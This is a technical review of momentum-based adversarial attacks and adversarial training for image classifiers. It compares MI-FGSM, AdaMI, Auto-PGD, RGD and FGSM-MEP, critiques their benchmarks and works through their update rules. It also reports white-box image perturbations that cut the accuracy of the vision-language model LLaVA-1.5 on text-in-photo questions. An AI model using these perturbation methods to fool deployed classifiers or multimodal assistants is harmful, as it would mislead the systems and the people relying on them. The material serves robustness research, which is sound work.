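Concavity is the most doubtful assumption. Tao and colleagues defend it by noting that a successful attack raises the loss and that the budget is small, but a convex function can rise too. When a classifier's logits are linear in the pixels, the cross-entropy loss is convex and its maximum lies at a corner of the budget. The loss of a deep network is neither convex nor concave, and there is no evidence that it is usually concave around a photograph.

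The theorem is also of little use for a ten-step attack. It bounds the loss of the average image, while the attack returns the last one. In the experiments λ was 0.999, so the decay factor fell by less than 1% over the whole attack. The proof for the version without per-pixel scaling contains a term proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which is a million for this λ. With μ = 1 and ten steps, this term is about 300,000 times as large as the corresponding term for ordinary gradient ascent, so the bound is valid but far too loose to guarantee anything.

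### What AdaMI gains in practice

Tao and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-34 with ε = 8, half the budget of most earlier tests, and ten steps. They applied their scaling to MI-FGSM and to a much stronger attack, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), and called the scaled NCS AdaNCS. They measured visible distortion with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a network extracts from the original and altered images. A higher score means more distortion.

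| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success on the "AT" defence | FID | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 32.1% | 11.7 | 20.7 s |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 32.9% | 30.3 | 20.9 s |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 33.0% | 34.6 | 23.8 s |
| NCS | 62.8% | 35.8% | 60.7 | 288.4 s |
| AdaNCS | 64.5% | 35.8% | 63.5 | 278.5 s |

AdaMI beat MI-FGSM by 1.6 points on Inception v3, but its examples were more distorted, so some of the gain may come from larger perturbations. AdaMI's ρ was also tuned with a grid search, while the other attacks were left at their standard settings.

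The gain varied with the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, AdaMI was ahead on all seven target networks by 2.0 to 5.4 points, but with Swin-T, a transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), it was behind on four of the seven. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, adding the scaling to VMI-FGSM or EMI-FGSM improved success on Inception v3 by about half a point. Tao and colleagues call some of the improvements marginal and suggest that AdaMI is best suited to white-box attacks because it is a better optimiser.

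AdaMI's white-box results look better than MI-FGSM's. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, fell from 47.3% to 20.9% under MI-FGSM and to 18.5% under AdaMI on questions about text in photographs. PrismVLM's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.0% and 21.5%, respectively.

NCS improved transfer far more than AdaMI did, but it took about 14 times as long as MI-FGSM and had twice the FID. MI-FGSM's FID was already well over twice that of I-FGSM. Each big improvement in transfer in this table came with a big increase in distortion.

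All five attacks scored within four points of each other against the adversarial training (AT) defence. These scores count every misclassified image, including those the network would get wrong without any attack. There are probably many of these, in which case I-FGSM did not cause most of the errors in its 32.1% score.

### Does an independent ranking agree?

Wang and colleagues (2026) benchmarked these attacks under the same settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps. Their benchmark includes ViT, a standard vision transformer, and a defence also labelled AT. The gradient counts per image in the next table are based on the settings in the original papers.

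| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v3 | ViT | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 38.9% | 15.4% | 40.8% |
| Global initialisation | 15 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 40.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 57.3% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 64.3% | 25.2% | 43.6% |

The order largely matches the results of Tao and colleagues. In both studies, NI-FGSM is barely ahead of MI-FGSM, and the attacks that use neighbours are well ahead of those two. EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are close overall, but in both studies VMI-FGSM does better on ViT-type transformers and EMI-FGSM does better on VGG-16. For an attacker with little computing power, global initialisation looks like the best choice, since it adds nearly 12 points on Inception v3 with five extra gradients.

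The benchmark's strongest gradient-based attack is MEF, which also uses neighbourhood conditional sampling. It reached 91.4% on Inception v3 and 68.4% on ViT. On the AT defence it reached only 47.6%, 8 points more than I-FGSM.

The benchmark includes earlier attempts to replace the sign, though not AdaMI, and they did poorly. Averaged over all 13 networks and defences, MI-FGSM scored 38.3%, the tanh attack 36.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM, which was also designed to fix the non-convergence of sign steps, 39.9%. Wang and colleagues point to both as newer methods that fail to beat the older VMI-FGSM (52.7%), and blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Their own benchmark gives the attacks equal numbers of steps, but VMI-FGSM still uses 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. Running MI-FGSM for longer would probably not close the gap in scores, since its transfer tends to fall after the first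 several steps.

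## Does momentum find stronger white-box attacks, and does training on them help?

Momentum adds little to white-box attacks on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, adding a short momentum term to PGD usually changes the measured robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and the longer memory of MI-FGSM can weaken the attack. A well-chosen step size matters more. The effect of training on momentum examples is less clear. ImageNet networks trained with a momentum attack have reached high robust accuracy, but those results do not isolate the effect of momentum from that of other training choices.

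### What the attack has to do in training

In adversarial training, the surrogate and the target are normally the same network (ensemble adversarial training is an exception). An attack's usefulness therefore depends on how far it raises that network's loss for a given number of gradient computations, not on whether its examples would fool other networks.

A result called Danskin's theorem shows why the height of the loss matters. Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce on an image. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ produces it, then

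$$\nabla_\theta\, \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

A trainer who finds $\delta^*$ can therefore hold it fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and use it to lower the worst-case loss. A weaker attack stops at a perturbation with a lower loss, so the weight gradient computed there is not the gradient of the worst-case loss.

The damage can be severe. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each attack. The network trained on PGD examples classified 44.4% of images correctly under PGD, while the one trained on FGSM examples managed 9.1%. They trace the difference to curvature, by which they mean how much the gradient changes along the FGSM step:

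$$R = \|\nabla_x L(x + \varepsilon s) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

During FGSM training, catastrophic overfitting set in just as the curvature surged. During PGD training, the curvature stayed low.

That second observation suggests that momentum should matter least on networks trained on good multi-step examples. If the gradient barely changes across the budget, successive steps already point in nearly the same direction, and an accumulated gradient has little to average out.

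### MI-FGSM's momentum against robust networks

In Dong and colleagues' 2017 tests, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the surrogates on nearly every image, so the tests cannot show whether momentum makes white-box attacks stronger. A difference would be easier to detect on adversarially trained networks, which are harder to fool.

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) compared PGD with a variant called Momentum PGD. This variant accumulates normalised gradients as MI-FGSM does, but clips the image back into the budget after each step, so its steps can add up to more than ε. All the networks tested below were trained with PGD. Three of the four tests used networks from Mądry's group, and Zheng and colleagues trained the network for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A lower figure means a stronger attack.

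| Data | ε | Steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Momentum PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 200, best of 50 starts | 89.49% | 89.29% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 100, best of 10 starts | 68.54% | 69.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100, one run | 45.09% | 45.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 100, one run | 14.59% | 17.73% |

Momentum did better only on MNIST, by the equivalent of about 20 images in a test set of 10,000. It did worse everywhere else, including by three points at the larger CIFAR-10 budget. The ranking on each dataset stayed the same when the attacks maximised a logit-based loss instead of cross-entropy. Zheng and colleagues concluded that momentum could not outperform standard PGD in a white-box setting.

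They don't explain why it should do worse. One likely reason is that clipping works badly with a long memory of past gradients. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive and the same size for 20 steps. The pixel soon reaches the edge of the budget and stays there, but with μ = 1 the accumulated gradient keeps growing, to 20 times the size of a single step's gradient. If the gradient then reverses, the pixel stays at the wrong edge for the 20 steps it takes to cancel the sum, whereas PGD would move it at once. Control engineers call the same fault integral wind-up. The original MI-FGSM mostly avoids this, because with steps of ε/T a pixel reaches the edge only at the last step.

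### How Auto-PGD works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), an attack that uses momentum quite differently. They wanted a version of PGD whose user chooses only the number of steps.

Each step first computes the point $z$ that ordinary PGD would move to. The attack then goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move:

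$$z_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\right)$$

$$x_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

Here η is the step size and $P$ clips the image to the budget and the valid pixel range.

This memory is much shorter than MI-FGSM's. Away from the edges of the budget, with a constant step size, the move on one pixel is

$$\eta\,(0.75\,s_k + 0.19\,s_{k-1} + 0.05\,s_{k-2} + \dots)$$

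where $s_k$ is the sign of that pixel's gradient at step $k$. The latest gradient has 75% of the total weight, compared with 10% at the tenth step of MI-FGSM with μ = 1. It always outweighs the earlier ones together. Except just after a restart, then, momentum in Auto-PGD never changes which way a pixel moves, only how far. In MI-FGSM it is the other way round. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by η per step under Auto-PGD, while one whose gradient flips every time moves back and forth by only 0.6η.

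Nor can the momentum wind up. The attack remembers actual moves, and a pixel stuck at the edge has not moved.

The step size starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. The attack reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these holds:

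- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss; or
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After halving the step size η, the attack continues from the best point it has found. It also outputs the best point of the whole run, whereas ordinary PGD outputs the last one. Large early steps search widely within the perturbation budget before smaller steps increase the loss near the best point found. In 100 steps, η can fall as far as ε/64.

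### Step size or momentum?

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four robust networks. Two came from Mądry's group, and two were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss. They gave PGD the same momentum term, ran it for 1,000 steps and tried seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. PGD's loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's at every step size. Auto-PGD also reached a higher loss for every number of steps tested, from 25 to 1,000, and almost always produced lower robust accuracy.

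Both attacks used identical momentum, so the improvement came from the shrinking steps and the returns to the best point, and is not evidence that momentum helps.

A larger comparison does isolate momentum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with and without it on dozens of published defences, with 100 steps, five random starts and three fixed step sizes. These are some of the robust accuracies when the attacks maximised cross-entropy:

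| Network | PGD, step ε/4 | with momentum | PGD, step 2ε | with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.24% | 55.21% | 56.24% | 55.30% | 55.08% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 31.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 91.03% | 89.40% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 94.10% | 93.80% | 95.27% | 94.32% | 93.14% |

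At a step size of ε/4, momentum changed robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points for 23 of the 25 CIFAR-10 defences tested at ε = 8/255. It had a larger effect on MNIST, lowering the accuracy of seven of the nine networks by between 0.25 and 1.2 points and leaving the other two unchanged. Gradients may be a poorer guide on MNIST, which would make averaging several of them more useful. On every MNIST network, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD did.

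At a step size of 2ε, momentum helped on 18 of the same 25 CIFAR-10 defences, typically by about a point. The reason is mechanical. A step that long always throws the pixel against one edge of the budget, so plain PGD can only jump between corners. With momentum, a pixel that has just crossed from −ε to +ε and must now go back lands at

$$\varepsilon - 0.75 \cdot 2\varepsilon + 0.25 \cdot 2\varepsilon = 0$$

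in the middle. Momentum partly corrects a step size that is too large, and a smaller step corrects it better. On the other seven defences momentum made the 2ε attack weaker, by more than six points in two cases. Croce and Hein suggest that defences on which the extreme step works best have distorted the loss so badly that PGD with huge steps is useful mainly as a kind of informed random search, and damping the jumps would spoil that.

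The two sets of results agree on MNIST and disagree mildly on CIFAR-10, where momentum with a short memory did no harm, but MI-FGSM's long memory made Zheng and colleagues' result 0.8 points worse at the standard budget. Neither set supports the idea that momentum finds much that PGD misses, which fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient-based attacks.

Nearly every later evaluation still used momentum, because two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn by maximising the difference of logits ratio, a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Square Attack.

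The choice of loss can matter far more than the update rule. A CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu classified 71.4% of images correctly when Auto-PGD maximised cross-entropy, but only 37.5% when it used the targeted logit loss. But on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients are reliable, the full AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.0%, less than a percentage point below the result with plain PGD.

### Training on Auto-PGD examples

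Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used Auto-PGD for training as well as testing. They trained several modern architectures on two-step Auto-PGD examples with ε = 4/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. For ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network whose first layers they had redesigned, each change to the recipe had this effect:

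| Training recipe (each row adds to the one above) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from a normally trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

A small vision transformer with similarly redesigned first layers ended at 72.5% and 48.1%. These were strong results for networks of that size on a demanding test. But the attack stayed the same in every row, so momentum cannot have contributed to the 12-point gain, which comes from the starting weights, the augmentation and the longer training.

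Two steps also leave very little of Auto-PGD. Under the published settings, and starting from the clean image, the initial step of 2ε pushes every pixel to the edge of the budget, which is exactly FGSM. At the second step, pixels whose gradient has kept its sign stay where they are. A pixel at +ε whose gradient has flipped moves to

$$\varepsilon - 0.75 \cdot 2\varepsilon + 0.25 \cdot \varepsilon = -0.25\varepsilon$$

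where plain PGD with the same step would have sent it to −ε. The run ends before the attack can take a single step at a reduced size. All that momentum does is hold back the pixels on which the two gradients disagree. The feature that made Auto-PGD better than PGD in the 100-step tests never comes into play.

Replacing ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD in an adversarial training recipe would not isolate the effect of momentum, because the two also differ in step size and in which point they return. A clean test would fix the network, the budget, the number of steps, the step size and the weight optimiser, vary only μ, repeat the training with several random seeds, and measure the result with AutoAttack. Several seeds are needed because if momentum changes the attack's results by a few tenths of a point, its effect on the trained network could easily be smaller than the variation between runs.

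### What a sign-free attack suggests about the solver

A stronger hint that gradient history might help in training comes from an attack whose inventors do not describe it as a momentum method. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether PGD needs the sign function. Simply removing it made the attack worse. They put this down to clipping, which throws away the size of any move that would carry a pixel past the edge. Their raw gradient descent, or RGD, keeps an unclipped perturbation δ in the background and clips it only when computing the gradient and at the end:

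$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \nabla_x J(x + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t), y), \qquad x^* = x + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_T)$$

Starting from zero, this gives

$$\delta_T = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_x J(x + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t), y)$$

The hidden perturbation is therefore an accumulated gradient with μ = 1 and no normalisation. MI-FGSM uses its accumulated gradient to choose the direction of the next step, while RGD uses it as the perturbation itself.

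Suppose a pixel has a budget of 1 and the attack makes three successive moves of +1.5, +0.5 and −1.2. If the attacker clips after each move, the pixel goes to 1, stays at 1 and ends at −0.2. RGD's hidden value goes to 1.5, 2.0 and 0.8, so the pixel ends at 0.8. The upward gradients were larger in total, and RGD's hidden value keeps the excess that clipping after each move discards.

Comparing RGD with raw-gradient PGD therefore tests fairly directly the effect of keeping history beyond the perturbation budget. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and seven steps, Yang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 44.54% with raw gradients and clipping, 43.19% with ordinary PGD and 42.88% with RGD. RGD lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with the raw-gradient version, but by only 0.3 compared with ordinary PGD, which uses sign steps. On four other robust CIFAR-10 networks, RGD beat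 PGD by 0.03 to 0.36 points at ε = 8/255 and by 0.3 to 0.8 at 16/255.

RGD's memory can build up an outdated sum, as Momentum PGD's seemed to do to its detriment. RGD's memory may help here because seven steps leave little time for that buildup, whereas Momentum PGD ran for 100. RGD's lead was largest early in the attack (47.6% against PGD's 52.8% after two steps, though PGD started from a random point) and shrank as both ran longer. If that pattern holds for MI-FGSM too, 100-step tests understate how much accumulation could help in training, where attacks rarely take more than ten steps.

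Yang and colleagues did train networks with RGD, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and tested them with ten-step PGD:

| Network | Attack steps in training | PGD training: clean, robust | RGD training: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 84.4%, 29.3% | 76.4%, 44.7% |
| ResNet | 10 | 79.4%, 38.2% | 78.4%, 47.2% |
| WideResNet | 5 | 89.8%, 37.9% | 86.2%, 52.2% |
| WideResNet | 10 | 80.5%, 48.3% | 86.0%, 52.2% |
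| Plain convolutional network | 5 | 86.9%, 26.0% | 82.7%, 42.8% |
| Plain convolutional network | 10 | 82.1%, 41.4% | 82.6%, 43.0% |

Taken at face value, these results show that the solver matters a lot, with gains of 14 to 17 points at five steps and 2 to 9 points at ten.

The PGD baselines are too weak to support that reading. A ResNet trained on PGD examples should score higher than 29% or even 38%. Huang and colleagues got 44.4% from ResNet-18 under an attack with twice as many steps. In Yang and colleagues' own attack tests, a similar network that Wong, Rice and Kolter had trained on single-step examples kept 47.5% accuracy under seven-step PGD. The WideResNet comparison at ten steps is more believable, but Mądry and colleagues had already reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% under seven-step PGD with training attacks of only seven steps. Most of RGD's advantage disappears in a comparison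 with that network.

The size of the effect is also suspicious, because an attack that finds 0.3 points more errors on an already trained network is unlikely to make a network trained on it 15 points more robust. In every architecture, the networks trained with five PGD steps also had higher clean accuracy and much lower robust accuracy than those trained with ten, as happens when the adversarial examples used in training are too weak. Yang and colleagues say they tuned all step sizes by grid search, so the cause is not obvious, but the baseline seems to have a problem other than the sign function.

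The choice of test attack is a smaller concern. The test used PGD, so any advantage from having trained on the test attack should go to the PGD-trained networks. AutoAttack would still have been a better test.

An attack that is far too weak, such as FGSM without safeguards, ruins adversarial training. Attacks that take several steps of a suitable size differ little on fully trained networks, and these experiments do not show convincingly that the differences grow during training.

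### Can early examples be too strong?

There is also an argument that a stronger attack is not always what a trainer should want. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close an adversarial example $x^*$ comes to a local maximum by asking how much further the loss could rise, according to its gradient, without leaving the budget:

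$$c(x^*) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (x' - x^*) \cdot \nabla_x J(x^*, y) = \varepsilon \|\nabla_x J(x^*, y)\|_1 - (x^* - x) \cdot \nabla_x J(x^*, y)$$

At the clean image the last term is zero, and $c$ is the linear estimate of how much FGSM's single step will raise the loss. $c$ falls to zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the limit of its allowed range in the direction of its gradient.

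They found that well-converged examples, those with a low $c$, made networks more robust when used late in training. Early in training, these examples were unnecessary and could even make the final network less robust. A network that has barely learned to recognise the classes gains little from the worst possible version of each image. They therefore started with poorly converged examples and required better convergence as training went on.

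If they are right, any extra strength from momentum would be useful only in the later epochs. But momentum probably adds the least strength then, because the network has become robust and its gradients vary little within the perturbation budget. Early in training, the gradients should vary more from step to step, so momentum could change the examples more, but stronger examples are least desirable at that stage.

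Results on ImageNet are consistent with the early stages of adversarial training being delicate. Singh and colleagues note that adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely, and that a recipe by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal raises ε gradually at the start. Singh and colleagues started from a normally trained network, which raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points across six architectures. This gain is far larger than any white-box gain from momentum on ordinary robust networks, but good starting weights may help for reasons unrelated to the strength of the early examples.

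## How is gradient history carried from one training epoch to the next?

A trainer can store the perturbation that the attack produced for each training image and start from it when attacking the same image in the next epoch. This gives single-step adversarial training a better starting point without extra gradient computations. The best-known version, FGSM-MEP, also keeps a running sum of gradient signs for each image. But with the published decay factor of 0.3, that sum almost never affects the new perturbation, so the method effectively just reuses the perturbation from the last epoch.

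### Why single-step training collapses

Stored perturbations are a remedy for catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training relies on FGSM to find examples with a high loss, which FGSM does reliably only if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. Training can undermine this condition because each weight update lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reached. The network may become robust across the whole perturbation budget, as intended, or the loss may come to rise and then fall before the end of the step.

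Let $s$ be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, as a fraction of ε, and suppose the loss along that line is

$$J(s) = J(0) + 4hs(1-s)$$

The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to $s = 1$, where the loss is back at its clean value. The loss has a peak of height $h$ halfway along the step, which an attack with half-length steps would find. Training on the FGSM example does not lower this peak. This is consistent with the surge in curvature that Huang and colleagues measured when their FGSM training collapsed.

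Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse by counting how many training examples fooled the network in each epoch. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. The success rate of FGSM dropped sharply at about epoch 20 when it started from the clean image, and at about epoch 74 when it started from random noise, as Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed. In both runs, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell to almost zero at the same time. Training on two-step PGD examples did not collapse.

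According to the paper's supplementary material, training from random starts collapsed at epoch 26 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and at epoch 105 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The training schedule also cuts the learning rate for the second time at epoch 105.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, looked more closely at the training examples. In their CIFAR-10 run with random starts, the collapse came at epoch 91. Most examples began with a loss between 1 and 3.5, but the number with a loss below 0.5 grew steadily until the collapse. They also noticed what they call label flipping, where most of the images that the network misclassified when clean were now classified correctly after the attack. In their view, training on such weak examples is much like training on clean images with random noise, which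 would explain why clean accuracy survives while robustness disappears.

To test whether weak examples cause the collapse, they left some out of training. Robust accuracy ended at 1.2% with the full training set and at 44.5% without the examples whose loss was below 1, about 20,000 of the 50,000. Leaving out only those with a loss below 0.5 did not help (4.8%). But leaving out the 500 or so examples with a loss above 4.5 raised the final accuracy to 43.7%, so weak examples cannot be the only cause. Some of these changes may only have delayed the collapse, since its timing already varied from epoch 74 to epoch 91 between the two teams.

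### Reusing perturbations to save gradients

Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from an adversarial start, since its first step supplies the starting point for its second. But that first step requires an extra gradient for every batch. Two earlier methods obtained an adversarial start with less computation.

Free-AT, from 2019, trains on each batch several times in a row, typically four or eight. Each time, a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Free-AT uses the weight gradient to update the network and the pixel gradient to update the perturbation. It keeps the perturbation between repeats and passes it on to the next batch, even though that batch contains different images. To limit total computation, it makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data.

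ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples), from 2020, carries perturbations from one epoch to the next. The ATTA paper found that examples made against the network in one epoch usually still fool it in the following epochs. ATTA stores each image's perturbation and continues the attack from there in the next epoch, so even one gradient step per epoch can build up a strong attack. Because training normally shifts and flips the images at random, ATTA has to match each stored perturbation to the new version of its image. It also clears the stored perturbations from time to time.

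An old perturbation used in this way is a transferred attack. The surrogate is the network at the time the trainer computed the perturbation, and the target is the same network some updates later. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 weight updates. Two versions of a network 391 updates apart should usually be far more alike than two networks with different architectures, so the perturbation should transfer well.

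### The three initialisations

Jia and colleagues wanted single-step training to have the benefit of two-step PGD with only as much computation as FGSM. They tried three sources for the initialisation.

FGSM-BP takes it from the previous batch. Let $x_k$ be an image in batch $k$ and $\delta_{k-1}$ the perturbation of the image that had the same position in the batch before. The new perturbation is

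$$\delta_k = \mathrm{Clip}\left(\delta_{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k + \delta_{k-1}, y))\right)$$

The two images are unrelated because the trainer draws batches at random, so the old perturbation can help only if it works to some extent on images in general.

FGSM-EP initialises each image's perturbation with the one it had in the previous epoch. The formula is the same, except that $k$ now counts epochs and the image does not change.

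FGSM-MEP, the version with momentum, adds a running sum of gradient signs over all past epochs. Let $u_t$ be an image's initialisation in epoch $t$ and $\sigma_t$ the sign of its new gradient. For each image, the trainer computes

$$\sigma_t = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + u_t, y))$$

$$g_t = \mu \cdot g_{t-1} + \sigma_t$$

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{Clip}(u_t + \alpha \cdot \sigma_t)$$

$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}(u_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t))$$

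The first line computes the gradient at the stored starting point, and the second adds its sign to the accumulated gradient $g$. The third line produces the perturbation used to train the network in this epoch, and the fourth prepares the initialisation for the next. The first epoch has no history, so the trainer starts from random noise, stores the resulting perturbation as the next initialisation and sets $g_1 = \sigma_1$.

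Unlike MI-FGSM, this method accumulates only the signs of gradients. It always moves the current example in the direction of the new sign, and the accumulated signs can affect only where the attack starts in the next epoch.

Jia and colleagues combined each initialisation with an additional term in the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_t, y) + \lambda \left\| f_\theta(x + \delta_t) - f_\theta(x + u_t) \right\|_2^2$$

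Here $f_\theta$ is the network's output. The term penalises the network when its output changes between the starting point and the end of the FGSM step, which encourages a smoother function around each image. They set λ to 10. (Their supplementary material also finds 10 best, but then gives the chosen value as 8.)

The penalty compares only two points, so it could miss a peak between them. In the one-dimensional example above, the loss is the same at both ends of the step from the clean image, and the outputs could be the same too. Varying the starting point from epoch to epoch makes the penalty less likely to miss such a peak.

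Storing the initialisation adds almost no training time. On CIFAR-10, training took 51 minutes with random starts and with each of the three initialisations. The penalty raised this to 73 minutes because the network's output at the starting point also affects the weight update. Multi-step training with PGD took 265 minutes.

### Why the accumulated signs have no effect at μ = 0.3

Jia and colleagues set the decay factor μ to 0.3. Every sign has a size of 1 unless the gradient is exactly zero, so after decay the history can be no larger than

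$$\mu\,|g_{t-1}| \le 0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

The new sign has a size of 1. Even if the gradient has pointed the same way in every earlier epoch, one new gradient in the opposite direction outweighs them all. The accumulated gradient therefore always has the same sign as the new gradient, and the fourth line of the method gives

$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}(u_t + \alpha \cdot \sigma_t) = \delta_t$$

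FGSM-MEP's next initialisation is the current perturbation, as in FGSM-EP, except at pixels whose new gradient is exactly zero. FGSM-EP leaves the perturbation at those pixels unchanged, while FGSM-MEP moves its starting point in the direction of the latest non-zero gradient sign. Exact zeros should be rare, since nearly every pixel influences a network's output.

The same holds for every μ up to 0.5. This threshold is exact in FGSM-MEP because the trainer has already discarded the gradients' magnitudes, whereas it was only approximate for MI-FGSM.

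Above 0.5 the history can matter. At μ = 0.6, three earlier signs that agree add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 = 1.18 and so can overturn a new one. At μ = 0.8, two are enough. The next table follows one pixel that starts at zero, with α = ε, and assumes that it meets the same gradient signs in both cases:

| Epoch | New sign | Sum at μ = 0.3 | Next start | Sum at μ = 0.8 | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
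| 1 | + | 1 | ε | 1 | ε |
| 2 | + | 1.3 | ε | 1.8 | ε |
| 3 | + | 1.39 | ε | 2.44 | ε |
| 4 | − | −0.58 | 0 | 0.95 | ε |
| 5 | + | 0.83 | ε | 1.76 | ε |

After the single negative sign in epoch 4, the pixel's starting point moves back to zero at μ = 0.3 but stays at the edge of the budget at μ = 0.8. In both cases the network trains on a perturbation of zero for this pixel in epoch 4, because the current example uses the new sign.

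FGSM-EP carries gradient history in its stored perturbation. Without clipping, its initialisation would be the random first start plus α times the sum of all past gradient signs, which is an accumulated gradient with μ = 1. Clipping shortens this history considerably. When α = ε, two equal signs in a row move a pixel to the edge of the budget from any starting point, which erases the effect of all earlier signs. Any history FGSM-MEP uses at μ = 0.3 is therefore this short history in the stored perturbation.

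Some of the published results are hard to reconcile with these equations. Jia and colleagues varied μ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and found that 0.3 gave the highest robust accuracy under each of three attacks. According to the equations, the five values from 0.1 to 0.5 all describe the same method, except where a gradient is zero. Jia and colleagues also report somewhat higher robust accuracy for FGSM-MEP than for FGSM-EP. These differences could come from random variation between training runs or from an implementation that departs from the equations. The pseudocode in the supplementary material gives the same updates as the equations, so it does not resolve the question.

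### Weighting each sign by the attack's success

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, revised the method because they thought that FGSM-MEP also accumulated unhelpful gradients. Their new version, FGSM-WMEP, gives each sign a weight that depends on how well the attack is working:

$$\Gamma_t = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(x + \delta)}{\mathrm{Acc}(x)}, \qquad g_t = \mu \cdot g_{t-1} + \Gamma_t \cdot \sigma_t$$

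Acc is the network's accuracy. If the network correctly classifies 80% of clean images and 48% of attacked ones, Γ is 1 − 48/80 = 0.4. The other three lines of FGSM-MEP stay the same.

A constant Γ would change nothing, because it would scale the history and the new sign equally. But if Γ drops suddenly, the old signs keep their larger weights and can outweigh the new one. With μ = 0.3 again, if Γ has long been 0.4 and a pixel's gradient has always been positive, the decayed history is 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.17. If Γ then falls to 0.1 just as the gradient turns negative, the sum is 0.17 − 0.1 = 0.07, which is still positive, so the next initialisation follows the old direction.

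This is a sensible response to a collapse, when FGSM's success rate drops abruptly and its latest gradients are probably the least useful. But the protection doesn't last long. If Γ stays at 0.1 and the gradient stays negative for another epoch, the sum becomes 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.1 = −0.08, reversing the old direction. A gradual decline would trigger the mechanism only if Γ lost more than 40% of its value every epoch.

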